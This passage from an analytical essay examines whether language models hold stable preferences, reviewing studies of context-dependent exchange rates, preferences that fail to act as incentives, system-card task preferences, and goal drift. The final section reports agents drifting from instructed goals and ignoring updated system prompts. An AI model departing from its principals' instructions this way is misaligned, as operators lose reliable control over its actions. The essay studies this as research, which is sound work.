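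The measure also doesn't account for signs. If an outcome goes from slightly good (0.5) to slightly bad (−0.5), the size of the ratio stays the same even though the preference has reversed.

A more basic problem is that the largest of five noisy estimates divided by the smallest exceeds 1 even if the true utilities haven't changed. If every utility had an independent error of about 10%, the result would typically be about 1.4, and with errors of nearly 30% it would be about 2.5, which is as large as the reported median. Each outcome appears in 980 votes per context, so errors that large are unlikely for utilities far from zero, but they are likely for utilities close to zero. For example, if an outcome has a true utility of 0.2 and the five estimates run from 0.1 to 0.3, every ratio with that outcome in the denominator will vary threefold. This probably explains the most extreme results,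 such as those for Mistral Small 4, where one pair in twenty changed by a factor of more than 155.

Random answers can also distort the ratio. Suppose A and B are 2 units and 1 unit better than "no change", and the model chooses each over "no change" as often as Thurstone's model predicts. If it now answers a tenth of the questions at random, the gaps appear to be about 1.5 and 0.9, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, even though the model's utilities have not changed.

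*LLMs Contain Multitudes* doesn't estimate how much the exchange rates would vary through noise alone. The resampled fits measure uncertainty about ranks. The checks on rewording and sampling temperature come from another experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy, and the researchers ran these checks only on Llama-3.3-70B. For that model, changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests, rewording the prompt in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. Chance alone would produce about one in twenty, so context clearly mattered more than wording for the country rankings. The votes are public, so anyone could measure the noise in the exchange rates by drawing five samples from the neutral context and calculating the same ratio of largest to smallest.

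In a repeat of the outcomes experiment, Qwen3-30B had to choose without reasoning first, and its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Both runs used the same number of votes. If their sampling noise was also similar, most of the original shift was real, but reasoning may have made the answers noisier. In the country experiment, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer in both orders 87.7% of the time without reasoning and 81.6% with it. Removing the reasoning also weakens the context, because the model no longer drafts anything in the style of a vlog or a news article.

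Swait and Louviere's method would better separate rescaling from changed exchange rates. If a single set of utilities, with a multiplier for each context, predicted held-out choices nearly as well as five separate fits, context would mostly be changing the scale or the noise. The significant changes in rank suggest that the single set would predict less well, but they don't show how much less.

### The model's values or the reader's

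A model that ranks debt higher in a Reddit post may value debt differently in that context, or it may be choosing what it expects a Reddit user to write. The researchers leave this open and note that their results show context-dependence either way. A developer who wants to know whether a safety test in one context will predict behaviour in another does not need to know which explanation is right.

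The cause of the shift matters for the coherence argument. A ghostwriter can argue for a tax cut on Monday and against it on Tuesday while wanting to satisfy the client on both days. If the models were doing this, their own preferences might be stable, and only their beliefs about what suited the reader would differ. The triage model that diagnosed rashes but referred chest pain had stable utilities in the same sense. If the models' values did change with the task, the assumption of stable preferences in the money-pump arguments would fail, unless the writing task was itself part of what the models valued.

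Some results of the country experiment fit the ghostwriting explanation. All five models favoured poorer countries more than their average when they wrote vlogs, and richer countries more than their average in the neutral context. Models that had learned the same conventions about how vloggers talk would behave like this. But the pattern also fits the researchers' suggestion that different contexts may activate different systems of judgement, which the models learned from different kinds of text. To test the two explanations, researchers could let the model finish its Reddit post and then offer it a choice that will not appear in the post. If the shift remained, the ghostwriting explanation would be less likely.

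The results also don't show models becoming more consistent across contexts as they become more capable. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five, was the least sensitive to context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. This is only weak evidence against the second step of the coherence argument, which holds that competent systems will stop making inconsistent choices. More capable models may be more sensitive to context because better writers adapt more to their readers. Differences between contexts are also easier to detect when a model answers consistently within each one, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

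### Whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly

A model can choose an outcome on a questionnaire without having to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would do better work to bring about outcomes they had ranked highly. They first fitted Thurstone's model to each model's choices in four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and group. They also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved.

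The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman paired texts each model wrote for outcomes in the top third of its ranking with texts it wrote for outcomes in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which text in each pair was better without seeing the outcomes.

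The text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, as the table shows.

| First text compared with second | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome, funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
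| Urged to make its best effort, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first result is weaker evidence against expected-utility maximisation than it looks. If an agent has nothing to lose by making an effort and prefers either outcome to neither, it will do its best in both cases. A comparison with prompts that offered no outcome gives stronger evidence. A maximiser that valued human life should work harder when lives are at stake than when nothing is, but Zhou and Ackerman found no improvement even when the outcome offered was saving 1,000 people. The models could have done better, since urging them to try harder improved their texts.

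The models may have doubted that a sponsor existed. They did respond to some promised outcomes, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse texts may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harm rather than a weighing of consequences. Urged models wrote longer texts with rarer words, including incident reports that were 66 words longer on average, but they may only have been following an instruction. A model could prefer some outcomes to others and still have no tendency to write a fuller report to bring about the ones it prefers.

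Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way do not act as incentives. Their evidence supports this for the tasks they tried, though a small effect remains possible. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes ended in ties. The highest win rate, 57.3%, came from the tenth of the pairs with the largest utility gaps, but the win rate did not rise steadily with the size of the gap. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of cost.

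Fitted preferences may still predict other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of earlier work, Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but found mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals resemble the original questionnaire because in each the model judges an option put to it.

Every money pump depends on the agent giving something up to get what it prefers, as when Yudkowsky's diner paid a penny for a better slice of pizza. If a model would not write a better essay to obtain an outcome it ranks highly, its questionnaire answers are weak evidence that it would pay a penny for that outcome. The experiment shows that a utility function can fit a model's stated choices well and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do, which is the fourth step of the argument. It doesn't show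 that the models violate any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Task preferences in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

A model's preferences between tasks are closer to its everyday behaviour than its preferences about nuclear wars or elephants. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of these task preferences in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, an unofficial online summary, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. For all the models in the study, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first of the models to significantly prefer tasks with more "agency", meaning complex work that it could explore on its own.

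These correlations show which tasks the model tends to prefer, but they don't give exchange rates. If a model usually chooses harder tasks and usually chooses more harmless ones, we still wouldn't know how much extra risk of harm it would accept for a harder problem. To find out, one would need to offer it choices between a harder task and a more harmless one, and vary how much they differ in difficulty and harmlessness.

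The preferences also do not seem to be fixed. The system card reports that pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites this as early support for its own conclusion. The paper adds that the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the models' welfare. *Section 5* of the online summary lists several signs that self-reports had become more reliable, including that the models were more robust to nudging than earlier ones. Both findings can be true, since a model can be harder to sway than its predecessors and still answer differently when someone else asks.

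*Section 5* also mentions that the preferences models expressed correlated with their internal representations of emotion. This is some evidence that the answers reflect more than the wording of the question. But if the answers and the representations both changed with the questioner, they could agree in every conversation even if the model had no single set of preferences across conversations.

A shift in preferences with the questioner challenges the assumption that preferences are stable, as do the results on writing tasks. Another part of the card collects impressions from Anthropic's staff. In it, Anthropic warns that even confident descriptions of the model's behaviour come from a particular context and may not hold in another. Anthropic also reports there that Mythos Preview stays on task in long programming sessions.

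### Goals that drift during a long task

Preferences can also change within a single task. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) studied it in tasks of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they evaluated tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and when the environment pushed them towards a competing goal.

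Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier stock-trading simulation with models from 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to reduce emissions. No stock served both goals. When the agent has invested its whole budget, drift is the share held in stocks that serve the other goal, so holding 30% in low-emission stocks in this test gives a drift of 0.3. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

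Many models drifted from their goal after taking over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, then let the model continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they started from the beginning, but they generally drifted further after taking over. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

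A model's own earlier actions could have the same effect. In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, which looks more like a failure to notice or accept the new instruction than a gradual change in how they weighed profit against emissions.

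Some of the apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. In a third test, the agent had to reduce emissions first and return to profit later. Several models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings. Such an agent may be pursuing the goal it was given but misunderstanding what the instructions cover. Menon and colleagues also built a second simulation, in which an agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency room, and found that the effect of taking over another agent's record depended heavily on the environment.

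Drift is more direct evidence about preference stability than the questionnaires are, because the agent makes a series of connected decisions about the same goods. Suppose a company runs two copies of Qwen3-235B with the same instruction to maximise profit. One starts afresh and sells the company's low-emission stocks. The other is given a record of earlier drift and buys them back. The company pays a fee on both trades and ends up with the stocks it started with, so it loses money even if each copy's choices are consistent within its own run.

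The newer models performed well, which supports the expectation that developers will remove harmful inconsistencies from the tasks they care about. But in these simulations the instructions determined how the agent should trade profit against emissions. An agent told only to maximise profit should give up any reduction in emissions for a little more profit, and it can follow that rule for 30 steps without having a utility scale of its own. Testing for such a scale would require letting the agent decide how to weigh profit against emissions, then checking whether it used the same weighting after a different history.
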